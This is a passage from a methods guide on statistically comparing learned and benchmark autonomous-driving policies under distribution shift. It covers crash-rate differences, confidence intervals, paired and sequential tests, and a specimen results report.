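| How many times as often as the benchmark does the learned policy crash? | 1/3 and 6/4 | 0.33 in training conditions, 1.5 in shifted conditions |
| How much does the shift raise each policy's crash rate? | 6 − 1 and 4 − 3 | 5 points (learned), 1 point (benchmark) |
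| How much more does it raise the learned policy's rate than the benchmark's? | 5 − 1 | 4 points |

The last figure is the excess rise. It equals the change in the gap between the two policies' crash rates, since the learned policy's rate goes from 2 points below the benchmark's to 2 points above it.

The learned policy crashes a third as often as the benchmark in training conditions but 50% more often in shifted conditions. Someone who tested in only one set of conditions could report the result truthfully and still miss the reversal.

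The learned policy's 5-point rise in crash rate is also hard to interpret alone. If the benchmark's rate had risen from 3% to 12% on the same tests, the learned policy would be safer in both conditions, and much of its rise would probably be due to harder tests.

The excess rise doesn't show which policy is safer either. Suppose a learned policy's crash rate rises from 0.1% to 3% under shift, while the benchmark's rises from 5% to 6%. The excess rise is 1.9 points, but the learned policy still crashes half as often as the benchmark in the shifted conditions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give a similar example with two image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One drops from 80% to 75% accuracy under shift and the other from 90% to 76%. They would call the first classifier more robust, although the second is still slightly more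 accurate on the shifted images.

### A reversal in simulated traffic

BehaviorBench, which tests policies in eight kinds of traffic, provides a real example. PPO trained among copies of itself, so traffic of those copies can represent the training conditions, and IDM traffic is a shift from them. The table uses the at-fault collision rates that Distelzweig and colleagues measured, each over 1,000 scenes.

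| Scenes | PPO, copies → IDM traffic | PDM, copies → IDM traffic | Excess rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 0.5% → 4.0% | 0.9% → 1.7% | 2.7 points |
| Routine | 0.3% → 1.4% | 0.2% → 1.2% | 0.1 points |

On the interactive scenes, the change in traffic takes PPO from fewer at-fault collisions than PDM to more than twice as many. On the routine scenes, the same change raises both policies' rates by about one percentage point. The excess rise therefore depends on the policy, the benchmark and the tests, and isn't a fixed property of PPO.

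Among its own copies, PPO leads by only 5 collisions to 9, so the reversal is less certain than PPO's own rise from 5 collisions to 40. (The next section covers intervals and tests for such figures.) PDM also reached far fewer of its goals, which helps keep its collision rate low.

### When ratios and differences disagree

In the invented example, the learned policy's crash rate rises more than the benchmark's whether we subtract or divide, but this isn't always so. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made traffic scenes more dangerous by changing how one other vehicle moves, for example making it brake or cut in. They kept only scenes in which a reasonable response would still prevent a crash. They ran two learned policies and a reference policy on about 100 original scenes and their edited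 versions. A run failed if the vehicle caused a collision or left the road.

| Policy | Original scenes | Edited scenes | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 8% | 7 points | 8 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 3% | 13% | 10 points | 4.3 |
| Flow Planner (learned) | 4% | 18% | 15 points (from unrounded rates) | 4.5 |

With the added danger, the reference policy's crash rate rises by the fewest points but by the largest factor. The learned policies' rates rise by 3 and 8 points more than the reference policy's. The two measures disagree whenever the policy with the larger rise in points started from a rate that was higher by an even larger factor. For example, Flow Planner's rise is about twice the reference policy's, but its starting rate is four times as high.

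The reference policy's ratio of 8 is also fragile, because its 1% crash rate comes from a single failure in 99 scenes. With two failures the ratio would be about 4, and with none it would be undefined. In either case, the rise in percentage points would change by only one point. This problem is common because a good benchmark policy hardly ever crashes in easy conditions.

Dividing one policy's rise by the other's is even riskier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) divides the rise in an image-recognition network's error rate by the rise for AlexNet, a fixed older network. This works because damaged images raise AlexNet's error rate a lot. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, however, PDM's at-fault rate falls from 0.9% to 0.7% when "normal" cars replace copies of PPO, while PPO's rises from 0.5% to 3.4%. Dividing PPO's rise by PDM's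 gives a meaningless −14.5. Subtracting PDM's change from PPO's gives an excess rise of 3.1 percentage points, which is easy to interpret.

Ratios also depend on whether we count successes or failures. *Fail2Drive* reports the relative fall in each policy's success rate, which is 19.7% for TCP (from 39.1% to 31.4%) and 1.8% for the rule-based expert (from 97.0% to 95.3%). If we count failures instead, TCP's rise by 13% and the expert's by 57%, so the shift appears to hurt the expert more. The change in percentage points is the same for both counts, at 7.7 for TCP and 1.7 for the expert.

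The difference between the two crash rates is the better default for simulated tests, where crashes are fairly common. It translates directly into extra crashes per 1,000 runs. The ratio is more useful when both rates are very small but are estimated from many crashes, because a difference of 0.01 percentage points sounds trivial even if it means twice as many crashes.

### What the benchmark's own rise shows

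In the invented example, the benchmark's crash rate rises by 1 point, so the shifted tests are harder for the benchmark. The excess rise depends on the assumption that they are harder by about the same amount for every policy. This could be wrong, because a shift may happen to involve the benchmark's particular weakness, or to leave it out.

*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares its learned policy, PlanTF, with rule-based policies on two sets of nuPlan scenarios. Test14-random is a random sample, and Test14-hard contains the scenarios hardest for PDM-Closed. The table gives nuPlan scores out of 100.

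| Policy | Replayed traffic, random → hard | Fall | Reactive traffic, random → hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 90.1 → 65.1 | 25.0 | 91.6 → 75.2 | 16.5 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 70.4 → 56.2 | 14.2 | 72.4 → 62.3 | 10.2 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 86.5 → 72.7 | 13.8 | 80.6 → 61.7 | 18.9 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded from the replayed traffic that rule-based methods struggle to generalise to rare situations, while PlanTF generalises better. The table doesn't support this. PDM-Closed was bound to do badly because the scenarios were chosen from those it had failed. The plain IDM policy, which wasn't used to select them, fell by about as much as PlanTF. In reactive traffic, PlanTF fell further than either rule-based policy. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues more generally that nuPlan's tests of rare situations partly reflect the limits of PDM-Closed's design.

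Image recognition has an extreme case of the same problem. The test set ImageNet-A consists of pictures that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures did little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while scores climbed steeply among the more accurate ones. Subtracting ResNet-50's own rise in errors on this set would therefore do very little to correct for how hard the pictures are for other networks.

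Even closely related rule-based policies can do badly in different scenarios. PDM-Closed is built from IDM, but Hallgarten and colleagues found that it did worse than IDM in scenarios with jaywalkers. It checks its possible speeds only two seconds ahead, and in two scenarios a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian was within that range. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025), IDM treats an attacking car as the car ahead and brakes early, which often prevents the crash. PDM crashes more because it predicts that other cars will keep a constant velocity. If both benchmarks start from similar crash rates, a learned policy's excess rise on these tests would be smaller with PDM as the benchmark than with IDM.

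A negative excess rise doesn't prove that a shift did no harm. Patrikar and colleagues' Singapore-trained policy had an excess rise of −0.10 points in Boston, even though a policy trained in Boston collided less often on the same scenes. If researchers can train such a policy, its crash rate is a useful fifth number because it measures how the same method performs in familiar conditions.

Another remedy is to use many benchmarks. Taori and colleagues plotted 78 standard image classifiers by their accuracy on ordinary and on shifted images, and fitted a line. A new classifier's "effective robustness" is its accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy the line predicts for it. A weakness in any one classifier has little effect on the line. Unlike the excess rise, this method also accounts for the starting level. Driving research rarely has enough comparable policies to fit such a line.

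### How the mix of conditions changes the answer

Readers usually want one overall crash rate for each policy. If a share *s* of driving takes place in shifted conditions, then

overall crash rate = (1 − *s*) × rate in training conditions + *s* × rate in shifted conditions

For the invented example, this gives:

| Share of driving in shifted conditions | Learned policy | Benchmark policy |
|---|---|---|
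| 10% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.9% |

The learned policy is safer overall if less than half of the driving is in shifted conditions. When the ranking reverses under shift, the break-even share is

break-even share = learned policy's lead in training conditions / excess rise

which is 2/4, or 50%, here. The weights have to use the same unit as the crash rates, so a rate per run needs shares of runs and a rate per kilometre needs shares of kilometres.

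On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, PPO's crash rate is 0.4 points lower than the benchmark's when PPO drives among copies of itself. Switching to IDM traffic raises PPO's crash rate by 2.7 points more than the benchmark's, so PPO loses its advantage once IDM traffic makes up about 15% of the runs. If the switch is to replayed traffic instead, PPO loses its advantage at about 2%.

Ratios can't be averaged in this way. In the invented example, the policies have the same overall crash rate when half of the driving is in shifted conditions. But the plain average of the two ratios, 0.33 and 1.5, is 0.92, which makes the learned policy look slightly safer. Dividing the benchmark's rates by the learned policy's instead gives 3 and 0.67, and their average of 1.83 makes the learned policy look much safer. Averaging the crash rates first and then dividing gives the correct overall ratio.

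Published averages depend on the mix in the same way. On HUGSIM, the closed-loop test built from reconstructed streets, Look weighted four difficulty tiers equally when averaging the scores. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with safety and comfort.

| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written planner, with UniAD's perception | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
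| DrivoR (learned) | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 35.3 |

The hand-written planner has a higher average than DrivoR, but the easy tier, in which the simulator adds no threatening car, counts for only a quarter of that average. If the easy tier had a weight above 61% and the other tiers shared the rest equally, DrivoR would have the higher average. Far more than 61% of ordinary driving is probably this uneventful, so the equally weighted average mainly measures performance in emergencies.

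### Reporting each type of shift separately

A single result for shifted conditions is an average over types of shift, and the results for each type can differ widely from it. Look's best hand-written planner beat UniAD's own planner by 9.7 points overall, but by 18.8 points when the simulator added a standing car and 17.8 when it added an oncoming one. When the added car steered at the vehicle, the hand-written planner was 1.0 point behind, well within the margin of error.

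The severity of each type matters too. Zeng and colleagues made a harder version of 64 scenes in which the car ahead brakes, by having it brake to a stop so that the vehicle behind had to react more strongly. Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 13% to 42%, while Diffusion Planner's rose only from 8% to 11%, so the gap between them grew from 5 points to 31. A report that mentions only "a braking car ahead" leaves out how hard that car brakes, which largely determines the result.

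An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. The camera-based policy SimLingo produces a description in words before it acts. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares SimLingo's results on Bench2Drive with and without this step. The step clearly helped on 14.5% of routes, clearly hurt on 23.6% and made no clear difference on the rest. The paper's comparison of published results shows that which policy does better can also depend on the test set. HiP-AD narrowly beats TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive's short routes, with a success rate of 69.1% against 67.3%, but on the long routes of Longest6 v2 its driving score is 7 against 23.

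A table of results by type should give both policies' crash rates and the number of runs for each type. It should also state the weights behind any average, even if they are just the numbers of test routes. Even equal weights imply that a wall across the road is as common as roadworks.

Crash statistics look like a natural source of weights. The US road safety agency NHTSA divides crashes into 37 types by what happened just before them, and publishes each type's share. But a type's share of crashes isn't its share of driving. Turning at junctions might make up 5% of driving and 20% of crashes because it is dangerous. Multiplying a policy's crash rate at junctions by 20% would count that danger twice. Crash shares are the right weights for a different quantity, the policy's crash rate in each type of situation divided by human drivers' rate there:

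policy's overall rate / human drivers' overall rate = *c*₁(*r*₁/*h*₁) + *c*₂(*r*₂/*h*₂) + … + *cₙ*(*rₙ*/*hₙ*)

Here *cₖ* is the share of human crashes that are of type *k*, and *rₖ* and *hₖ* are the crash rates of the policy and of human drivers in that type of situation. The formula works only if the types cover all crashes and someone has measured the human rates. Coverage is a problem in practice. Zeng and colleagues could generate valid test scenes for only 11 of the 37 types, and those 11 account for 46.9% of crashes.

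Often nobody knows what mix of conditions a vehicle will meet. If one policy has the lower crash rate in training conditions and in every type of shift, it also has the lower average crash rate under any mix. If not, researchers can report the break-even share and let readers judge whether the real share is likely to be above or below it. A break-even share of 2% calls for caution, because a vehicle could easily spend that much of its time in unfamiliar traffic. At 50%, a rough estimate of the mix is enough to choose between the policies. With several types of shift there is no single break-even share, but researchers can vary one type's weight at a time and report which weights change the ranking.

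## Statistical uncertainty and what a report should contain

In the invented example, the learned policy crashed on 60 of 1,000 shifted routes and the benchmark policy on 40. Another 1,000 routes of the same kind would give different numbers, perhaps 52 and 47. A report should therefore show how far its crash rates could be from the rates in a much longer test.

Researchers usually express statistical uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole experiment many times with new routes, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true crash rate. An interval covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation, such as the choice of routes. It doesn't account for an unrealistic simulator or an unsuitable benchmark.

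### Intervals for a single crash rate

If runs are independent and each one either has a crash or doesn't, the number of runs with a crash follows a binomial distribution. The Wilson interval works well here. For *k* crashes in *n* runs, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the invented example, this gives:

| Policy | Training conditions | Shifted conditions |
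|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) | 6.0% (4.7% to 7.6%) |
| Benchmark | 3.0% (2.1% to 4.3%) | 4.0% (3.0% to 5.4%) |

A simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works for 60 crashes but not for very few. For 2 crashes in 1,000 runs, it gives an interval of −0.08% to 0.48%, although a crash rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval for the same data is 0.05% to 0.73%. Under the publication checklist attached to Distelzweig and colleagues' paper, error bars should not include impossible values, and authors should state which source of variation the bars cover.

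Crashes per kilometre need a different formula, because several crashes can happen in one kilometre. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. For *k* crashes in *D* kilometres, a close approximation to the 95% interval is

from (√*k* − 0.98)²/*D* to (√(*k* + 1) + 0.98)²/*D*

Suppose each route is 250 metres long and a run ends at its first crash. In the shifted conditions, the learned policy drives 240 km and the benchmark, which gets stuck more often, drives 200 km. The learned policy crashes 0.25 times per kilometre (0.19 to 0.32) and the benchmark 0.20 times (0.14 to 0.27). The learned policy therefore crashes 50% more often per run but only 25% more often per kilometre.

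The Poisson interval is too narrow if one mistake can lead to several crashes, so counting only the first crash in each run is safer.

### The rule of three

A policy with no crashes in 1,000 runs doesn't necessarily have a crash rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* crash-free runs in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For 1,000 runs, this probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper limit. The general rule is

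upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule also works for distance. After 240 km without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is 3/240 per km, or one crash every 80 km.

Lin and colleagues' freeway policy had no crashes in 1,000 runs in its training traffic, so its true crash rate there could be as high as 0.3%. Showing that a rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 crash-free runs, which is one reason researchers use shortcuts such as importance sampling.

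Another common method, the bootstrap, fails when none of the observed runs contains a crash. It resamples those runs, so every new sample also has no crashes. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of policies at gaps of different widths. It measured decision accuracy, the average of how often a policy passes cleanly when it can and how often it stops when it should. One version of PlanT 2.0 always passed cleanly when it could and never stopped when it should have, so its decision accuracy was 0.50, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.50. The interval has zero width because the sample had no variation, and it doesn't show that the true value is exactly 0.50.

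### Running both policies on the same routes

Some routes are hard for any policy. If both policies drive the same routes, this difficulty partly cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that the crashes on the 1,000 shifted routes overlap like this:

| | Benchmark crashes | Benchmark doesn't crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned policy crashes** | 25 | 35 |
| **Learned policy doesn't crash** | 15 | 925 |

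The difference in crash rates depends only on the 50 routes where the outcomes differ. If *b* is the number of routes where only the learned policy crashes and *c* the number where only the benchmark does, the difference and its 95% interval are

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

The two policies' crash rates differ by 2.0 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.4. If we ignore that both policies drove the same routes, the interval widens to 0.1 to 3.9. An unpaired test would need about 1,900 routes per policy to match the precision of the paired one.

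Pairing helps more when the two policies crash on more of the same routes. Here, both crashed on 25 routes, but if their crashes were unrelated, we would expect only two or three shared routes, and pairing would hardly help.

McNemar's test uses the same 50 routes. If the policies were equally likely to crash, each of these routes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

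(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (35 − 15)²/50 = 8

The corresponding p-value is about 0.005. This is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15, in either direction, if the two policies were equally likely to crash. When the policies differ on few routes, it is better to calculate this probability exactly from the binomial distribution, which gives 0.007 here. The other 950 routes don't affect the result, because both policies had the same outcome on them.

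The intervals for the two separate crash rates, 4.7% to 7.6% and 3.0% to 5.4%, overlap even though the paired difference is clearly above zero. Overlap is therefore a poor test of whether two policies differ. Bulat and colleagues say that the ranking of a rule-based expert and a learned policy called TFv6 is uncertain because their intervals overlap. The expert's decision accuracy is 0.74 (0.67 to 0.81) and TFv6's is 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68). But even if we treat the two results as independent, the interval for the difference is about 0.04 to 0.24, which favours the expert.

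Pairing is less effective if repeating a run in the simulator can give a different result. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed, the number that sets the simulator's random choices, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. All five runs therefore count as crashes, even though their driving scores vary.

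### What published totals can show

Many papers report only each policy's total number of crashes, not which routes both policies crashed on. The totals still limit the range of possible p-values for a paired test. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, PPO had 5 at-fault collisions in 1,000 scenes among copies of itself, and PDM had 9. Depending on how many scenes had collisions under both policies, the exact p-value is between 0.12 and 0.42, so PPO's lower count could easily be due to chance. In IDM traffic, where PPO had 40 collisions and PDM had 17, the p-value is below 0.01 regardless of the overlap.

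Hu and colleagues give intervals for the improvements in driving score and route completion from their correction stage, CLRE, but not for its effect on collisions. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of two Poisson rates comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

e^(1.96√(1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂))

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two crash counts. For VAD with and without CLRE, the counts are 97 and 117, and the factor is 1.31. Per route, the true effect of CLRE could be anything from 37% fewer collisions to 9% more. Per kilometre, it is between 10% and 48% fewer. The evidence for an improvement is therefore stronger per kilometre, although several collisions on one route aren't independent and the true intervals may be wider.

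The same paper's test without the feasibility check had 17 collisions, compared with 10 for the full version over nearly the same distance. If collisions are independent and the check has no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 25% of the time. The check may well prevent crashes, but 27 collisions are too few to tell.

A large percentage change can also come from a small number of collisions. *MOVER* (2026) reports that a new way of directing a learned policy's attention reduced open-loop collisions from 29 to 18 in a test on 5,119 recorded situations. That is a 38% reduction, but if the 47 collisions were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. The paper gives the counts next to the rates and does not interpret relative changes in them.

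### How many routes are enough?

Researchers should choose the number of routes before testing. For a paired comparison, a useful approximation is

number of routes ≈ 8*q*/*d*²

where *d* is the smallest difference in crash rate worth detecting and *q* is the share of routes on which the policies' outcomes are likely to differ. This many routes gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* at the usual 5% level. With *q* = 5% and *d* = 2 points, the answer is 1,000 routes. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take 4,000, because halving *d* quadruples the number.

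Researchers can estimate *q* with a small pilot test. If they use the pilot's routes to choose settings or decide which shifts to test, they shouldn't also count those routes towards the final result.

### An interval for the excess rise

The excess rise in the invented example is 4 points. Its uncertainty comes from the uncertainty in the gaps between the two policies' crash rates under training and shifted conditions. Suppose that both policies crash on 5 of the training routes, only the learned policy crashes on another 5, and only the benchmark crashes on another 25. The gap on the training routes is then −2.0 points (−3.1 to −0.9). If all routes are independent, the interval for the excess rise is 2.3 to 5.7 points.

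In practice, routes at the same junction share its layout and often its traffic. Suppose that the routes in each set of conditions come from 50 locations, with 20 routes at each. A bootstrap that resamples whole locations allows for their similarity:

1. Draw 50 locations at random from the training set, allowing repeats, and keep all 20 routes at each one with both policies' results.
2. Do the same for the shifted set.
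3. Calculate the four crash rates and the excess rise from these routes.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the training and shifted routes share locations, as in *Fail2Drive*, researchers should bootstrap by resampling locations, keeping each location's four results together (the learned and benchmark policies, each on the training and shifted routes). With only a handful of locations, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow.

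The effect of grouping can be large. If each location has *m* routes and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two routes at the same location, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 20 routes per location and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1.95, so the interval becomes 1.4 times as wide. The excess rise is then 4.0 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.4.

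*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports two intervals for the effect of further training on a learned policy, ReCogDrive, and its tendency to drive in the correct direction. Resampling individual scenes gave an interval of −0.015 to −0.011. Resampling whole recorded drives, each containing several scenes, gave −0.021 to −0.008, about three times as wide.

The evidence that the ranking reversed is good only if the two gaps have opposite signs and both intervals exclude zero. Zhu and colleagues also look for opposite signs when they compare the effect of training under two ways of carrying out a planned path. Training lowered one ReCogDrive model's score by 0.236 (0.169 to 0.300) when the vehicle followed its plans exactly, but raised it by 0.218 (0.165 to 0.273) when a simulated controller steered the vehicle, so the effect of training did reverse.

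### Repeated runs counted as independent

Repeating a route provides less information than running a new one. In 2023, the CARLA leaderboard ran 20 routes five times each, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023). If results from the same route have a correlation of 0.5, those 100 runs contain about as much information as 33 independent runs. If every repeat gives the same result, the 100 runs contain only as much information as 20 independent runs.

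Repeated runs on the same route also make the rule of three less reliable. After 1,000 crash-free runs on 200 routes, the upper limit on the crash rate is 0.3% if repeats are as informative as new routes, but 1.5% if they add no information.

Repeated runs of a route are useful for measuring the simulator's randomness. To avoid counting them as new routes, researchers can average each route's results before calculating the confidence interval across routes.

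### One training run standing for a method

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training data. A number called the training seed determines these choices. Two policies trained by the same method with different seeds can have very different crash rates.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results from two repetitions of the same experiment in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The rate of catastrophic failure on the easiest setting ranged from 8% to 50% depending on the training seed, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. With 50 test runs per policy, random variation between runs would produce a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so most of the variation came from training.

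The two repetitions used the same method, but their average failure rates differed by 7 to 8 points at each of three difficulty levels. Researchers who train each of two methods only once could easily mistake a difference this large for progress.

Seeds don't always matter this much. In a robot arm experiment, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that one method's results varied between seeds no more than expected by chance. With another method, SmolVLA, four policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10. The study tested whether a single success rate could explain all of a method's results, and the same test would be sensible for driving policies.

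Suppose that five seeds of the learned policy in our example have crash rates of 3%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 9% in the shifted conditions. The average is 6%, and the interval for the method's average crash rate is about 3.2% to 8.8%. This interval includes the benchmark's 4%, so the evidence that the method produces worse policies than the benchmark is weak. There can still be clear evidence that the particular version with a 6% crash rate is worse than the benchmark.

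Testing each policy more times can't replace training with more seeds. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained three policies for each design and tested each of them nine times. On a test with 36 routes, that makes 972 test runs but only three training runs. Even if all three seeds beat the benchmark, a two-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives a p-value of 0.25. With no losses, it takes six seeds to get below 0.05.

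If training a large policy many times is too expensive, the report should limit its claim to the version tested. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) does part of this by stating that its results come from one trained version and aren't averages over retrained models.

### Many shifts tested without correction

Suppose a policy is no worse than the benchmark under any of 20 shifts. If researchers test each shift separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A report that mentions only the "significant" shifts would then be misleading.

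Holm's method corrects for testing several shifts at once. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose five shifts have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. The first two are significant because they are below 0.01 and 0.0125. The third is above its threshold of 0.0167, so the method stops there. Without the correction, the first four would count as significant.

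The correction should cover every comparison the researchers make, including those they leave out of the published tables. Zhu and colleagues follow this rule. In one experiment, they compared 38 quantities before and after training, including a measure of whether the vehicle drove in the correct direction. Both intervals for the change in this measure were below zero, but its corrected p-value was 0.134, so they didn't treat the change as a real decline.

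*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) combines the correction with paired tests. It runs each policy for 100 episodes in training conditions and 100 in shifted conditions, with the same routes and random seeds for every policy. A policy that doesn't crash in 100 episodes could still have a true crash rate of about 3%.

A report can instead name one main comparison in advance, such as the excess rise over all shifts, and present the results for individual shifts as exploratory.

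### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the results after every 200 routes and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 makes false positives more likely. With five checks, the chance of declaring a difference between two equally safe policies is about 14% instead of 5%. Adding more routes after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

Sequential tests allow evaluators to check results repeatedly. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP, for runs that either succeed or fail. Evaluators first choose a maximum number of runs and an acceptable error rate. STEP then computes whether to stop or continue for each possible pair of success counts. It spreads the permitted error evenly across the runs, so a 5% error rate over 500 runs adds 0.01% per run. At each point, it makes the set of counts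 that end the test as large as the error accumulated so far allows.

Snyder and colleagues tested STEP on robot arms. In one experiment, a policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with objects like those in its training, but in only 28% with a different towel and mug. They ran 50 trials in each condition, but STEP would have detected the difference after 8 to 13, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. For two policies with success rates of 0% and 3% in simulation, STEP needed 225 trials per policy, while two older sequential methods needed 329 and 417. The simulation result is more relevant to driving, where crash rates are often only a few percent.

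Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to scores between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value *X* = 1 and updates it after each pair of runs:

new *X* = old *X* × (1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the two policies' scores, and *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier runs. If policy 1 is no better than policy 0, *X* doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researchers can therefore stop and declare policy 1 better as soon as *X* reaches 20.

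To apply this to the invented example, we treat the benchmark as policy 1 and score each run 1 if it has no crash and 0 if it does. With *ξ* = 0.4, *X* is multiplied by 1.4 on routes where only the learned policy crashes and by 0.6 on routes where only the benchmark does. After all 1,000 routes, *X* is 1.4³⁵ × 0.6¹⁵, or about 61. If the routes where only one policy crashes were evenly spread, *X* would pass 20 after about 730 routes. These figures are slightly optimistic because we chose the best value of *ξ* in hindsight.

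More detailed scores can reduce the number of trials a test needs. In one set of simulated robot tasks with a limit of 2,000 trials, STEP needed 1,280 trials when each was scored as a success or failure, while N-SCORE needed 598 with partial credit for completed steps. A driving test could similarly score near misses or impact speeds, but the result would then apply to that score and not to the crash rate.

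Both methods require independent runs, and 20 routes at one location are still not independent. One solution would be to give N-SCORE a single score per location, such as the share of routes there without a crash. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate differences, and it invalidates the ordinary intervals above.

### "No significant difference" and equal safety

A test may miss a real difference between policies because it includes too few runs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) tested a monitor that handed control to a second, more cautious system when the estimated risk became too high. In 160 simulations, TransFuser++ collided with another vehicle 48 times without the monitor and 5 times with it, which is a convincing improvement. The paper also describes the 5 collisions as "similar" to the 8 of another policy, TFv6. However, an unpaired interval for the difference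 in collision rates runs from 6.2 percentage points in favour of the monitored system to 2.4 points against it, so the two could differ considerably.

In the robot-arm experiments with STEP, a policy's success rate fell from 68% to 59% when distracting objects appeared more often, but 100 trials in each condition weren't enough to reach a decision. Snyder and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the distractions are harmless. They estimate that confirming a difference of this size would require a test of up to 500 trials.

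Researchers need a non-inferiority test to show that a learned policy is about as safe as the benchmark. The test checks whether the learned policy's crash rate exceeds the benchmark's by more than a margin chosen before testing. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the learned policy's crash rate minus the benchmark's, and the learned policy passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

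Suppose a retrained policy crashes on 42 of the 1,000 shifted routes and the benchmark policy crashes on 40. Both crash on 25 of these routes, the retrained policy alone on 17, and the benchmark alone on 15. The retrained policy's crash rate is 0.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.3), which is far from statistically significant. It still fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, because it could be 1.3 points worse than the benchmark. If the same pattern continued, it would pass after about 1,900 routes in total.

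The policy would pass with a margin of 2 percentage points, but the benchmark crashes on only 4% of the routes, so that margin would allow up to 50% more crashes. The report should justify the margin by how much extra harm is acceptable. A weak benchmark also makes the test too easy, since a policy can pass it and still drive badly.

### A specimen report

The table below shows a completed report for the invented example, assuming the learned policy was trained in simulated Boston and tested in simulated Singapore. Every interval comes from resampling whole locations, so the intervals are wider than they would be if routes were treated as independent.

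| Item | Specimen entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy versions | Learned policy 2.1, trained once with seed 7. The results apply to this version, not to the training method. | Treating one training run as typical of a method |
| Plan | Before testing, we fixed the number of routes and chose the excess rise as the main comparison. We didn't stop early. | Choosing the comparison or stopping point after seeing the results |
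| Shift | Singapore instead of Boston, with left-hand traffic and different road layouts. IDM cars in both cities. | Blaming one change for the effect of several |
| Crash definition | Any contact with a road user or object. The run ends at the first crash. At-fault crashes under nuPlan's rule: learned 7 in Boston and 48 in Singapore; benchmark 18 and 28. | Comparing rates that count different events |
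| Driving done | 1,000 routes of 250 m per city, at 50 locations. Each policy drove each route once. Learned: 245 km in Boston, 240 km in Singapore. Benchmark: 225 km and 200 km. | Counting repeats as new routes, or hiding differences in distance |
| Crash rates, Boston | Learned 1.0% (0.4% to 2.3%); benchmark 3.0% (1.8% to 4.9%) | Judging the shifted results without a starting level |
| Crash rates, Singapore | Learned 6.0% (4.3% to 8.4%); benchmark 4.0% (2.6% to 6.1%) | Treating measured rates as exact |
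| Overlap of crashes | Both, only learned, only benchmark: 5, 5 and 25 in Boston; 25, 35 and 15 in Singapore | Ignoring the pairing |
| Comparison (learned minus benchmark) | Boston −2.0 points (−3.5 to −0.5); Singapore +2.0 (0.1 to 3.9); excess rise 4.0 (1.6 to 6.4) | Mistaking a larger rise for a higher crash rate |
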